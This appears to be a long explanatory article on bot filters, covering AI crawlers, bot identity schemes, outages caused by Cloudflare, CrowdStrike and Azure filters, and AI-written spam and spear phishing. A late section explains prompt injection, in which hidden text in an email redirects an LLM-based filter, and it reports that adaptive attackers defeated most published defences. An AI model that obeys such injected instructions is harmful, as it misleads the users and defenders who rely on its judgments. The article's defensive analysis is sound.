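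Blocking bots that identify themselves accurately can quickly reduce a site's load. PatronView's owner found that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor. At that rate it would read 819,000 pages a week. The site's server delivered 1.28 million pages in the week the crawler was blocked.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) tested about 4,000 news and misinformation sites and found that those that actively blocked AI crawlers did so only by the name in the request. A crawler can avoid this kind of block by giving a false name, so the block mostly affects crawlers that give their real names.

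Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, only 23% of reputable sites had such a ban. AI companies that obey these files therefore have easier access to misinformation than to good reporting. This won't necessarily make their models worse, because companies can buy news articles from publishers and remove bad sources before training.

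### DataDome's test of 21,491 sites

Few popular sites seem to block bots thoroughly. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites in 15 industries. Of these sites, 65.3% let in all ten without a challenge, and only 2.4% stopped all ten.

DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits if other sites look defenceless, and Rijo notes that nobody has independently audited its figures. The test also doesn't distinguish careless sites from those that let bots in on purpose. A newspaper may want every bot to see its homepage but still guard its archive, and a shop may protect only its login and payment pages. Many defences also respond to repeated requests, so a quick test of a homepage might not trigger them.

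The result is still a useful measure of how open the web's front pages are. It also helps explain why modest defences work, since a scraper that has trouble with one site can move on to thousands of others.

### Archives, researchers and people with unusual browsers

The people these filters block often have little in common except unusual-looking software. Iaso acknowledged that Anubis would lock out anyone who turns off JavaScript, uses a text-only browser or has a computer too old to run a modern browser. Ormandy ran into Anubis while trying to read the Linux developers' mailing list without a desktop browser. Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, a notice that Anubis shows to visitors, asks them to turn off privacy tools such as JShelter for the site. Proof of work is at least easier for blind visitors than a picture puzzle, because the browser solves it for them.

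People who use a VPN, a service that sends their traffic through a shared server to protect their privacy, share an IP address with many strangers. One scraper among them can get everyone at that address blocked.

Ordinary users often can't tell what has gone wrong. In *Ai-BOT protection issues*, a thread on the forum for the router software OpenWrt, a user who could no longer copy the project's code or open its forum blamed the new defences. Someone else pointed out that the forum didn't use Anubis and that the project's host had also had trouble. The user may have been wrong about the cause, but had no easy way to check.

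Web archives and search engines lose whole pages. Iaso warned that Anubis would keep a site out of search engines. One stored copy of a page from the publisher AK Press contains only Anubis's notice. Hundreds of local news sites already limit the Internet Archive's access, and Chowdhury adds that Cloudflare no longer gives its "verified" status to bots that reproduce content in full. That would seem to exclude any web archive unless Cloudflare makes an exception.

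Researchers who study the web with automated browsers can also get misleading results. If a site blocks the browser or shows it a different page, they may measure Cloudflare's rules instead of the site. This is worse than a simple refusal because they may not be able to tell from the data that it happened.

New search engines face the same blocks but are not well known enough to get the exception Google gets. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,500 sites, which found that sites allowed popular search engines' crawlers more often than others. According to Chowdhury, Google supplies about 88% of the visitors that sites get from search engines and similar services. Few owners can risk losing those visitors by blocking Google's crawler, even though it also collects material for Google's AI products. They would lose far fewer visitors by blocking a small search engine.

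### Asking bots to identify themselves

These errors happen because filters have to guess who is visiting. Several newer schemes would let a bot prove its identity and let a site state its terms. Chowdhury reviewed their status in September 2026.

| Scheme | What it does | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Proves which operator sent a request | The site or its CDN | IETF draft standard |
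| AI Preferences | States whether bots may use pages for training or search | Nobody | IETF draft standard |
| Pay Per Crawl | Charges a crawler for each page | Cloudflare | Private test |
| terms.txt | States and enforces terms and prices for each purpose | The site itself | Working prototype |

With Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator signs each web request, much as mail senders sign email with DKIM, and the site checks the signature against a key on the operator's own website. This would let a site block everyone who falsely claims to be ClaudeBot without blocking Anthropic.

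Checking signatures takes little computation. Chowdhury's prototype, which also checks the site's terms, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. Even on the day PatronView received 3.6 million requests, that would have taken 12 to 39 minutes of processor time.

Payment could discourage scraping more than puzzles do and, unlike puzzles, would bring the site money. In Chowdhury's example, a training crawler pays $0.002 a page, so copying PatronView's profiles would cost $3,000. The one-second puzzle would cost the scraper about $12 for the same pages. But nobody knows the right price. Cloudflare has begun to move from charging for each page fetched to paying publishers when an AI answer uses their work, because the number of fetches is a poor measure of a page's value.

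A website's terms can also allow access for groups that crude blocks shut out. DeVault (2025) published rules for the code-hosting service SourceHut that allow bots to collect data for search engines, open-access research and archives, but not for training AI models without permission. Bots must identify themselves and keep their requests slow enough not to affect other users. A machine-readable version would let crawlers follow such rules automatically.

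A signature can't prove that a bot's stated purpose is true, and a scraper can avoid identification by leaving its requests unsigned. Sites therefore still need a filter for unsigned visitors, who include nearly all people. *Clear Human Web* proposes that a person vouch for every visitor's software through a digital proof that the browser presents at each site. People without a suitable proof would risk exclusion, and a badly designed proof could let websites track everyone else. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) instead proposes verifying AI agents, which spares people from verification but doesn't identify scrapers that pose as human.

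Bulk downloads don't require a site to know who is collecting its data. EFF suggests shared providers that would collect data once and supply it to many AI companies, which could prevent a lot of duplicate crawling. This would help less with agents that need the current version of a page, or with badly written crawlers, whose operators already ignore the lists and downloads that sites offer.

### Who decides which bots get in?

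The main objection to signed identities and payments is that they could give a few companies control over who may read the web. More than a fifth of websites are behind Cloudflare, so its default settings already determine what many new crawlers can see. Its payment scheme works only for sites that send their traffic through Cloudflare. In *tracsvn and gitea under ai bot attacks*, lnicola, a contributor to the mapping-software group OSGeo, trusted Cloudflare but objected to routing traffic through it because the company would be able to read users' passwords when they logged in.

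Payment could also entrench the companies that sites can't risk refusing. At $0.002 a page, a new search engine would pay $2 million to index a billion pages, while Google would probably go on paying nothing. Site owners could exempt search engines from the charge, as Chowdhury's example does, but the exemption wouldn't be automatic.

Chowdhury replies that the technology doesn't require a gatekeeper, because anyone can publish a key, and any site can check signatures and set its own terms without a CDN. The prototype takes about 600 lines of code. Bandara and colleagues would go further by having sites limit the speed of identified agents instead of blocking them, which would give newcomers some access from the start.

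The reply is right about the technology, but email suggests that open standards may not be enough. Anyone can sign email with DKIM, but large providers decide whose signed mail to accept, mostly by reputation. Small websites won't have time to judge thousands of crawlers, so many will probably rely on a list maintained by Cloudflare or one of its rivals. A new search engine could then prove its identity and still have trouble accessing many sites.

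## How do filters themselves cause outages?

A single bad update to a shared filter can take thousands of unrelated sites offline, even though their own servers are running normally.

### The outage of 18 November 2025

The file that broke Cloudflare's network listed the traits its bot detector checks for. A database query produced a new version every five minutes, and each version went to every server. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions to make one user's bad query less likely to affect other users. According to Cloudflare, the query that produced the file requested a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, it returned columns from a second copy of the table as well as the first, so the file listed traits more than once.

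The file normally contained about 60 traits, and Cloudflare's software accepted at most 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but that would be only about 120 traits, so the number must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. The newer version of the software could not handle a file over the limit and crashed. The older version kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, which affected only sites that blocked bots.

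Engineers took more than two hours to find the cause. They were updating the database one part at a time, and the file was bad only when the query ran on an updated part. So the network kept recovering and failing, which looked more like an attack than a software fault. The engineers suspected the Aisuru botnet, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the cause, and at 14:30 they replaced it with an older copy.

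The failure caused further problems inside Cloudflare. Its error-reporting tools used so much processing power that they slowed pages that still worked. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which was also down. After the repair, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour, as retries do in a metastable failure. The last services recovered at 17:06.

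### Why an untested file went everywhere

Cloudflare says it sends the file out often and fast because "bad actors change their tactics quickly". It tries new software on its employees' traffic first, then on a growing share of customers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published a month after the outage, acknowledged that the company had not done the same for configuration, the settings and data that control how the software behaves. Cloudflare made the database change gradually, but the resulting corrupted file still went to the whole network within seconds.

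Cloudflare wanted fresh files to keep up with attackers, but that doesn't explain why nothing checked them. A program could have counted the traits and rejected the file in a fraction of a second. A short trial would probably have worked too, because Cloudflare's first automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. If each file had spent ten minutes on 1% of the servers, most of the network would probably have kept the old file. The bot detector would then have run ten minutes behind the attackers, which seems a small drawback. *Code Orange* says that if the detector had fallen back on default settings, it would at worst have lost its "realtime fine-tuning".

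Frequent updates also require a very low error rate. A system that releases one file every five minutes releases about 105,000 a year. To limit worldwide failures from bad files to one a decade, at most one file in a million could be harmful. This is easier than it sounds because most files differ little from the one before, but nobody can inspect them all by hand.

### Four other failures

On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a firewall rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in web pages. Graham-Cumming (2019) explained in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the rule contained a badly written search pattern. Part of it looked for any text, followed by any text, followed by an equals sign. The software can divide a message between the first two parts in many ways, and it may try them all before giving up. A three-character test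 message took 23 steps, while one seven times as long took 555. Real requests are much longer, and the rule used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's web servers worldwide. Engineers had set the rule to observe traffic without blocking it, but it still had to run on every request.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Like a web filter, it gets frequent updates so that it can respond to threats "at operational speed", in the company's words (quoted in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*). On 19 July 2024, one of these updates made the software read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This didn't help computers that were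 already stuck in a loop of crashes and restarts. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that about 8.5 million computers were affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of computers were back online by 29 July.

Microsoft's Azure failed on 30 July 2024 after a DDoS attack. Microsoft first said that an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it", as The Stack (2024) reported. In a later review, reprinted in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), it instead said that the defences had stopped the attack by 10:45 with little harm to customers, and that the outage began an hour later, as the defences were switching off. A power cut at one European site kept traffic flowing through the protection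 system there, and an unrelated routing mistake sent traffic from other continents to it as well. The resulting congestion affected water utilities, courts and banks, according to a BBC report cited by SecurityWeek.

Cloudflare's next big failure came on 5 December 2025, when it was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers had rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity (TechInformed, 2025). To catch attacks, Cloudflare's firewall needed to examine longer requests (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers introduced that change gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had been in the older software for years. The newer software, which had crashed in November, was unaffected.

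| Failure | What changed | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | A firewall rule | About 80% of its traffic | 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Data used to detect threats | About 8.5 million computers | Up to ten days |
| Azure, 30 July 2024 | Routing after a DDoS attack | Some customers in several regions | About two hours, with some errors for eight |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Data used to detect bots | Most of its core traffic | About three hours |
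| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A firewall testing tool | About 28% of its traffic | 25 minutes |

### Fast routes for changes that weren't urgent

None of the three changes that broke Cloudflare's network was urgent. Graham-Cumming lists the worldwide release of a "non-emergency" rule among the causes of the 2019 outage. The November failure began with a change to database permissions. The December outage came from a change that could have waited, which Cloudflare released everywhere at once even though it was rolling out a more urgent change gradually.

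Attackers' speed still contributed indirectly to these failures. Cloudflare built a very fast way to change its network partly because it sometimes has to respond to an attack within minutes, but staff also used it for routine work. In the 60 days before the 2019 outage, Cloudflare made 476 changes to its standard firewall rules, about one every three hours, and its procedure let all such changes skip the usual rollout stages. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an engineer's analysis, pointed out that Cloudflare had no way to change the firewall in only part of its network, so any mistake would affect the whole network.

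This means a company can slow down most changes without giving attackers much of an advantage. *Code Orange* says near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary".

Releasing changes quickly does help when something needs fixing. In December, Cloudflare reversed the faulty change at 09:11, and the whole network had recovered by 09:12. Staged releases limit how many people a mistake affects, but if engineers have to release the correction in stages too, those already affected may wait longer for it.

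### Would the web be more reliable without these filters?

Ordinary changes also cause outages. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that belonged to its customers, a quarter of those it handled for them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces this to a new clean-up program. The program was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left one value blank, so the server sent the full list and the program began deleting everything on it. Full recovery took just over six hours.

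No filter was involved, and Cloudflare had written the program as part of its work to prevent outages. Hochstein (2026) noted in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the company was automating a dangerous manual job to make it safer. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes another ordinary failure, on 29 September 2026. A routine update cleared some caches at a busy time, and requests to a shared service rose to about 20 times their normal level. Automatic health checks then kept restarting machines that couldn't reach an overloaded network, which left fewer machines to do the work. Microsoft's AI services in Sweden were unreliable for nearly six hours.

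Filters seem to cause a large share of the widest failures. Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019 and said no other in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. The July 2019 outage also came from a filter. Two cases at one company prove little, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A web firewall changes often and handles nearly every request to the sites behind it, so any mistake is very visible. A fault in a storage service affects only the sites that use it.

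The November outage offers some evidence of what attackers would do without the filters, because several well-known sites bypassed Cloudflare for up to about eight hours. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Aaron Turner, a security specialist, who said that one company had seen a huge increase in log volume and was still working out how much of it was malicious. Some of the increase was probably harmless, because a company that bypasses a CDN starts to log the requests that the CDN's cache used to answer.

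*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that the social network X stayed available after it switched away from Cloudflare at about 13:40. It became slower, especially far from its own data centres, with network delay rising from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds in Tokyo and from about 4 to 8 in Seattle. But X has a large network of its own, and attackers had less than a day to exploit the change. A small site might have done much worse, and the sites that managed to leave Cloudflare were probably among the best prepared.

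Cloudflare has also switched off its own filters at times. In 2019 it ended the outage by turning off its web firewall worldwide, and kept it off for 45 minutes while engineers tested a repair. Graham-Cumming doesn't mention any resulting break-ins, though the firewall couldn't count the attacks it would have stopped while it was off. In February 2026, Cloudflare turned off one of its bot detections because of false positives and warned customers that it would catch less automated traffic, according to a status notice in IsDown's *Bot Management Issues* (2026). I haven't found a measurement of what the extra bots did. Turning filters off for a random sample of sites would settle the question, but it would be hard to justify to the sites' owners.

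A rough comparison still favours filters. A site fully affected by all three Cloudflare failures between July 2019 and December 2025 lost just under four hours of service. The Mirai botnet kept KrebsOnSecurity offline for nearly four days in 2016. At that rate, filters would prevent as much downtime as they cause if they spared a site one such attack about every 150 years. This leaves out visitors whom filters wrongly block, but there would have to be many of them to reverse the result for a site that attracts attackers.

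Most site owners, however, could keep these filters and update them more slowly, rather than go without them. To judge that option, we would need to know how many attacks succeed because a new rule arrives an hour late. Graham-Cumming gives one example of why delay can matter. In May 2019, soon after the announcement of a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, Cloudflare saw a huge increase in attempts to exploit it. This justifies releasing emergency rules quickly, but not the other few hundred rule changes.

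### One company in front of a fifth of websites

About 20% of all websites used Cloudflare in December 2025, according to the survey company W3Techs, cited in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). Krebs on Security gives the same figure and attributes it to Cloudflare's own estimate. The figure counts every site equally, regardless of traffic, so Cloudflare's share of the pages people read could be quite different.

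A Cloudflare outage also doesn't affect all of its customers. ThousandEyes found that the November failures were concentrated among sites that used the bot detector. These included X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Relying on one company can make many sites fail at once, even though it doesn't necessarily increase the total time they are down. If 1,000 sites each fail for an hour a year, they lose 1,000 hours of service whether they fail separately or together. But if two shops' sites depend on the same filter and it fails, customers of one can't switch to the other. ThousandEyes points out that an office could lose its email, project software and customer records at the same moment, with no earlier sign that the three had anything in common. A backup service may turn out to depend on Cloudflare too.

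Martin Greenfield, who runs an IT consultancy, advised companies after the outage to use several DNS providers and spread their protection across more than one vendor. This helps only if the second provider can replace the first. If every request has to pass through both, an outage at either one can take the site down. The company must also be able to switch, and in November many couldn't because they had no access to Cloudflare's dashboard or Cloudflare also ran their DNS.

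A second provider costs money and needs staff who understand both systems. Large companies can manage this, but one provider is probably still the right choice for a small site. It therefore makes more sense to ask Cloudflare to limit how far its failures spread than to expect millions of site owners to prepare for them.

### What has Cloudflare changed?

In 2019 Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks. The promise didn't cover configuration changes in general, and releasing such changes without stages caused both outages in 2025. When the December outage happened, more than two weeks after the bot-file failure, Cloudflare was still working on repairs that it believed would have limited the damage.

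By spring 2026, Cloudflare had announced that a new system, Snapstone, releases most of its internal configuration changes gradually, watches for errors and automatically reverses a change if it finds any. The company expects that a repeat of the November mistake would affect only a small percentage of traffic. It has also set up emergency access to 18 important internal services, so that engineers aren't locked out by the failure they are trying to fix, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April. CrowdStrike made similar changes after its own failure, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra release stages and checks.

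Releasing updates in stages delays each one, but a company can still release them often. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare began more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs, starting new ones before earlier ones had finished.

Some customers have to receive changes first. On that system, Cloudflare starts with customers on its free service and sends updates to its most critical customers more slowly. This is sensible for the network as a whole, and free users still get protection they might not be able to afford. But it also means that free users' sites, such as the choir's, test software that critical customers, such as the bank, will use later.

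Another danger is that held-back changes pile up. On 30 September 2026, a pause on updates to some of Azure's network equipment expired, and many updates resumed within a short period. They overwhelmed a shared service and disrupted customers in more than 30 regions.

Cloudflare also promised more kill switches, which let staff turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once. A kill switch had ended the 2019 outage within two minutes. But the December outage began when engineers used one on the testing tool. Although they followed the standard procedure, nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. Emergency controls need as much testing as the features they turn off, but they usually get less because people seldom use them.

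It is too early to know how well the repairs work. As of August 2026, Cloudflare's list of major incidents showed no worldwide failure after December 2025, although it left out the one of 20 February. Without these repairs, Cloudflare went more than six years between the firewall failure of 2019 and the bot-file failure of 2025, so even a full year without one would be weak evidence that they work. Smaller faults continue, such as a delay in some firewall updates that outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) recorded on 25 November 2026. The cause wasn't clear, but a site owner under attack that morning might have had to wait for a new block to take effect.

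### When a filter breaks, should it let everyone in?

A filter that "fails open" lets all traffic through when it stops working, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. Cloudflare's newer servers failed closed in November. Its older servers failed closed only for sites that blocked requests with low bot scores, because the fallback score happened to be zero. If the fallback score had been 99, those sites would have let all requests through.

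Cloudflare now tries a third option first, which it calls "fail stale". If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. This suits the bot detector, since a file from an hour ago is nearly as good as a new one. In Azure's failure of 30 September, some gateways similarly reconnected their customers by loading stored settings after about 30 minutes. Old settings are less useful against a new threat. A firewall that reverted to its rules from before the React flaw would have kept sites online but exposed to the flaw.

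If there is no usable old version, Cloudflare chooses whether each product fails open or closed. The right choice depends on what the site would lose from downtime and from a break-in. Suppose an online shop loses $10,000 for each hour it is closed, and a break-in would cost it $1 million. It should stay open without its filter if the chance of a break-in during that hour is below 1%. A news site has less to steal, so it should usually fail open. For a hospital's patient records, a few hours without outside access may be better than an irreversible leak.

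Failing open may not keep a site available. If a filter normally stops 99% of bot requests, failing open lets in 100 times as many, which may overload a small origin server. Visitors then get an error page, and the owner may have to pay for the extra traffic.

Attackers can also exploit a filter if they can predict how it will fail. If a certain request crashes a firewall that fails open, letting traffic through unchecked, an attacker can send that request and then the real attack. If the firewall fails closed, blocking all traffic, the same request takes the site offline. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that some of its services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

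## What changes when attackers and filters both use AI?

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred thousand malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught since February 2022. It found that by April 2025, language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had written at least 51% of the spam in this sample and 14% of the business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks an employee to send money.

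### How to tell who wrote the spam

Emails don't record whether a person or an AI wrote them, but people wrote nearly all email before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A detector that flags an earlier email as AI-written is therefore almost certainly wrong, which let the researchers measure their detectors' false positive rates. They also generated emails with several models to see how many the detectors caught. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release, and the published figures come from the most precise one.

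This makes the estimate more trustworthy than most counts of web bots, because companies that count bots have no old traffic they know to be entirely human.

The estimate covers only mail that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps spam get past Barracuda, the true share is higher. It also can't distinguish a scam that a model invented from one that a person drafted and a model corrected.

Much of what AI does for attackers looks like correction. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) says the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but conveyed no more urgency than the others. Some were reworded versions of a single message. Hao told TechRepublic that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and fix errors, while Columbia Engineering quotes Hao as saying that they mainly use it to improve the quality of their emails. An email's text doesn't show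 which motive matters more, because the same rewording serves both.

Some companies give higher figures. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, repeats a claim by KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails use AI. KnowBe4 sells anti-phishing training, and its figure covers a different kind of mail. Claims about AI-run botnets rest on less evidence. Press coverage of NETSCOUT's new capacity in 2026 described botnets as "AI-driven", but no public measurement shows how many are. The attacks that set records in 2025 needed only hijacked devices and a command to send traffic.

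AI doesn't seem to have greatly increased the amount of spam. By Kaspersky's measure, spam's share of email fell slightly in 2025, even though AI was probably writing at least half of all spam by then. Writing the messages was already a small part of the cost of spamming, as Storm's templates showed.

### Fraud that fits its victim

Automated writing matters more for fraud that targets one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a program that searched the web for information about each target, wrote a personal email and sent it. Fifty-four percent of recipients clicked the link in the email, the same as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary scam emails. With help from a person, the program's rate rose only to 56%. The experiment had 101 participants in four groups, too few to show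 that the program and the experts were equally effective.

A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, had 7,700 participants. Emails that a model had tailored to each person got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. The advantage therefore came from the research into each target, which used to take a criminal's time and can now be automated for very little money.

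Such emails are also harder to filter. Blocklists catch senders who write to many people, so they may never include a fraudster who sends a single convincing request to an accountant.

### Messages without copies

Blocking a message once enough users report it works only if the remaining copies are similar. Suppose a spammer sends one message to a million people, 1% of recipients report it, and the provider blocks it after ten reports. About 1,000 people receive it before the block. If the spammer instead has a model write 1,000 versions and sends each to 1,000 people, each version gets its tenth report at about the time the last copy goes out, too late for the block to protect anyone.

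Rewording also defeats older filters that count words. In tests on SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, up to 73.7% of spam got through after a language model had reworded it. Swapping in words from a dictionary worked at most 0.4% of the time. The model cost 0.17 cents per email, so rewriting every message in the Storm pharmacy campaign would have cost about $590,000, more than 200 times the campaign's sales. Spammers are therefore more likely to write some versions and send each many times, which fits the reworded variants that Barracuda found.

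Rewording a message with AI doesn't change its link, the bank account it lists or the server that sent it, so filters can still match those. But if wording becomes less useful for detecting abuse, filters have to rely more on the sender's reputation. Legitimate mail from a choir or a new company is then more likely to be blocked if its mail server has no reputation yet.

### Agents in a real browser

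An AI agent that operates a person's own browser has that person's internet address, logins and browser settings. It passes tests that check for a modern browser, such as Anubis, and often passes CAPTCHAs too. A filter can still look for actions faster than a human could perform, but an agent can slow down. A site that blocks the agent may lose a customer who asked it to buy something.

These agents were still a small part of AI traffic at the end of 2025, and they are an expensive way to copy a website. If a model costs 5 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and an agent reads 10,000 tokens on each page, copying PatronView's 1.5 million profiles would cost $750, about 60 times what the one-second puzzle would cost a scraper. Agents are more likely to cause trouble where one successful visit is worth a lot, such as on login pages and in ticket sales.

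### Trying again until something works

Attackers can test a message by mailing it to their own accounts before sending it to targets. If each version independently has a 2% chance of reaching the inbox, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 versions will get there. Writing 100 versions might take a person days, but it takes a model minutes. Barracuda thinks attackers already compare wordings this way.

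Defenders can make it harder for attackers to test messages by hiding the filter's decisions. If a provider accepts every message and silently moves the bad ones to the junk folder, a spammer without a test account can't tell which ones were filtered, and an honest sender can't tell that an invoice went to junk. Defenders can also use models to write test attacks without waiting for a real campaign. But an attacker needs only one version that works, and can keep it secret until it is too late to block.

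### What a filter gains by reading

A language model can classify a message by its meaning, which a filter that only counts words can't do. The pharmacist's email about a Thursday meeting, which a word-counting filter sent to junk, should have a better chance of reaching the inbox if the filter uses a language model.

How well a model judges an email depends partly on what it is asked. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) gave chatbots 20 emails, four from each of five groups. Anthropic's Claude recognised only one of the four phishing emails written by OpenAI's GPT when asked about the email's intention, but all four when asked how likely the email was to be suspicious. The models are now very old and the sample was tiny, but the 2024 phishing experiment also found that models did significantly better when asked to look for suspicious emails.

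A strict filter may also block legitimate mail. If a provider receives 500 million legitimate messages a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means it blocks 500,000 of them.

The model also has to process every message it judges. For a provider that handles a billion messages a day, averaging 500 tokens each, that is 500 billion tokens a day. At 5 cents per million tokens, this costs $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. A large provider can afford that, but it comes to $25 per million messages, which Rao and Reiley estimate is about what spammers paid to send that many. The provider would also have to pay this rate for legitimate mail.

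Using AI filters to read all the spam sent worldwide, which Rao and Reiley estimated at 90 billion messages a day, would cost about $820 million a year. That is four times what they estimated spammers and their merchants took in.

The obvious remedy is to have cheap filters handle the easy cases first. If blocklists, signatures and word counts settle 98% of messages, the model has to read only 20 million a day, and the bill falls to $500. Spammers could raise the bill again by writing messages that the cheap filters can't classify, but they would presumably do this only if some of those messages also got through.

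Having a model read each incoming request helps websites less. PatronView received 3.6 million requests on 22 April 2026, and using 500 tokens to check each one would have cost the owner about $90. The checks would also have done little to identify scrapers, because a request for a donor's profile looks much the same whether a person or a scraper sends it.

### Messages aimed at the model

Unlike a filter that counts words, a filter that uses a language model may follow instructions written in the email it is checking. The model receives its own instructions and the email as one stream of text, with no completely reliable boundary between them. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker adds text that the model may treat as an instruction, for instance about how to classify the email. The attacker can also hide this text from the human reader while leaving it readable to the model.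 *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that prompt injection works through web pages and emails that a model reads on someone's behalf, even if the attacker never prompts the model directly.

Defences include training models to ignore such instructions, marking which text is untrusted, and having a second model check for attacks. They often do well in their inventors' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although success rates against most of them had been near zero in the original tests. Models have improved since, but defences still need to be tested against attackers who adapt, because a filter that stops last month's attacks may do badly against someone who can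 keep probing it.

Limiting what the model can do protects more reliably. If a mail filter can only give each message a score, a successful injection gets one bad message into an inbox. An assistant that reads the same message and can also send mail or pay bills could do far more damage. Older checks, such as verifying signatures, remain useful because no text in an email can give it another company's valid signature.

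### When programs respond to each other

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of conflict between automated systems, is about bots that were all built to help. It covers the first ten years of Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that fix links, spelling and vandalism. On the English edition, a bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, while a human editor undid other people's edits about three times. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years without their owners noticing.

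Bots make far more edits than people, however, so they have more chances to undo one. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) rechecked the data and concluded that most of these reversals were routine upkeep. For example, if an editor renames a page twice, a bot has to replace the link that another bot updated the first time. Real fights happened but were rare. Wikipedia also requires bots to have approval and a known owner, so someone could usually stop a fight once they noticed it. A website has no such way to reach the owner of an anonymous scraper.

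*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of AI systems could fail even if each one works as intended. The systems could fail to coordinate, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude in ways people don't want. One of the paper's risk factors, destabilising dynamics, fits the contest between bots and filters well. Systems that respond to each other quickly can amplify a small disturbance, as trading programs did in the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010.

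The early retries by OpenAI's page fetcher suggest how this might happen on the web. Suppose a site replies "service unavailable" to any client that sends more than 1,000 requests an hour. If 1,500 people ask ChatGPT about the site's pages in an hour, the fetcher exceeds the limit and starts retrying. If every question got that reply, the site would receive three or four requests per question, or 4,500 to 6,000 in all. A filter that learns from traffic could classify this as an attack and tighten the limit, which would cause more retries.

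This example combines real retries with a conjectured reaction from the filter. No public report describes AI systems taking down a site through such a loop. Hammond and colleagues also rely partly on small experiments and comparisons with older technology. Still, ordinary retries and health checks have prolonged several outages without any AI, so the loop would require only a familiar mechanism with more participants.

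### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders also use AI to find flaws in software before criminals do. Someone then has to check each reported flaw and fix the real ones, and for much of the internet's basic software, that person is a volunteer.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, were among the first to complain about AI-written security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and several hours. About a fifth of the reports that year were AI-written nonsense, and only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. A sender could produce a plausible report in a minute at almost no cost, much as a spammer can produce a new advertisement.

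Stenberg responded by ending curl's rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026, as he explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Like the campaign against spammers' banks, this made the unwanted activity less profitable instead of filtering it, but honest researchers lost their rewards too.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they can send many more reports. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, checked Anthropic's public list of results and found that maintainers had fixed 202 flaws across 113 projects after five months. By November 2026 they had fixed 217, and another 4,866 had been reported to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

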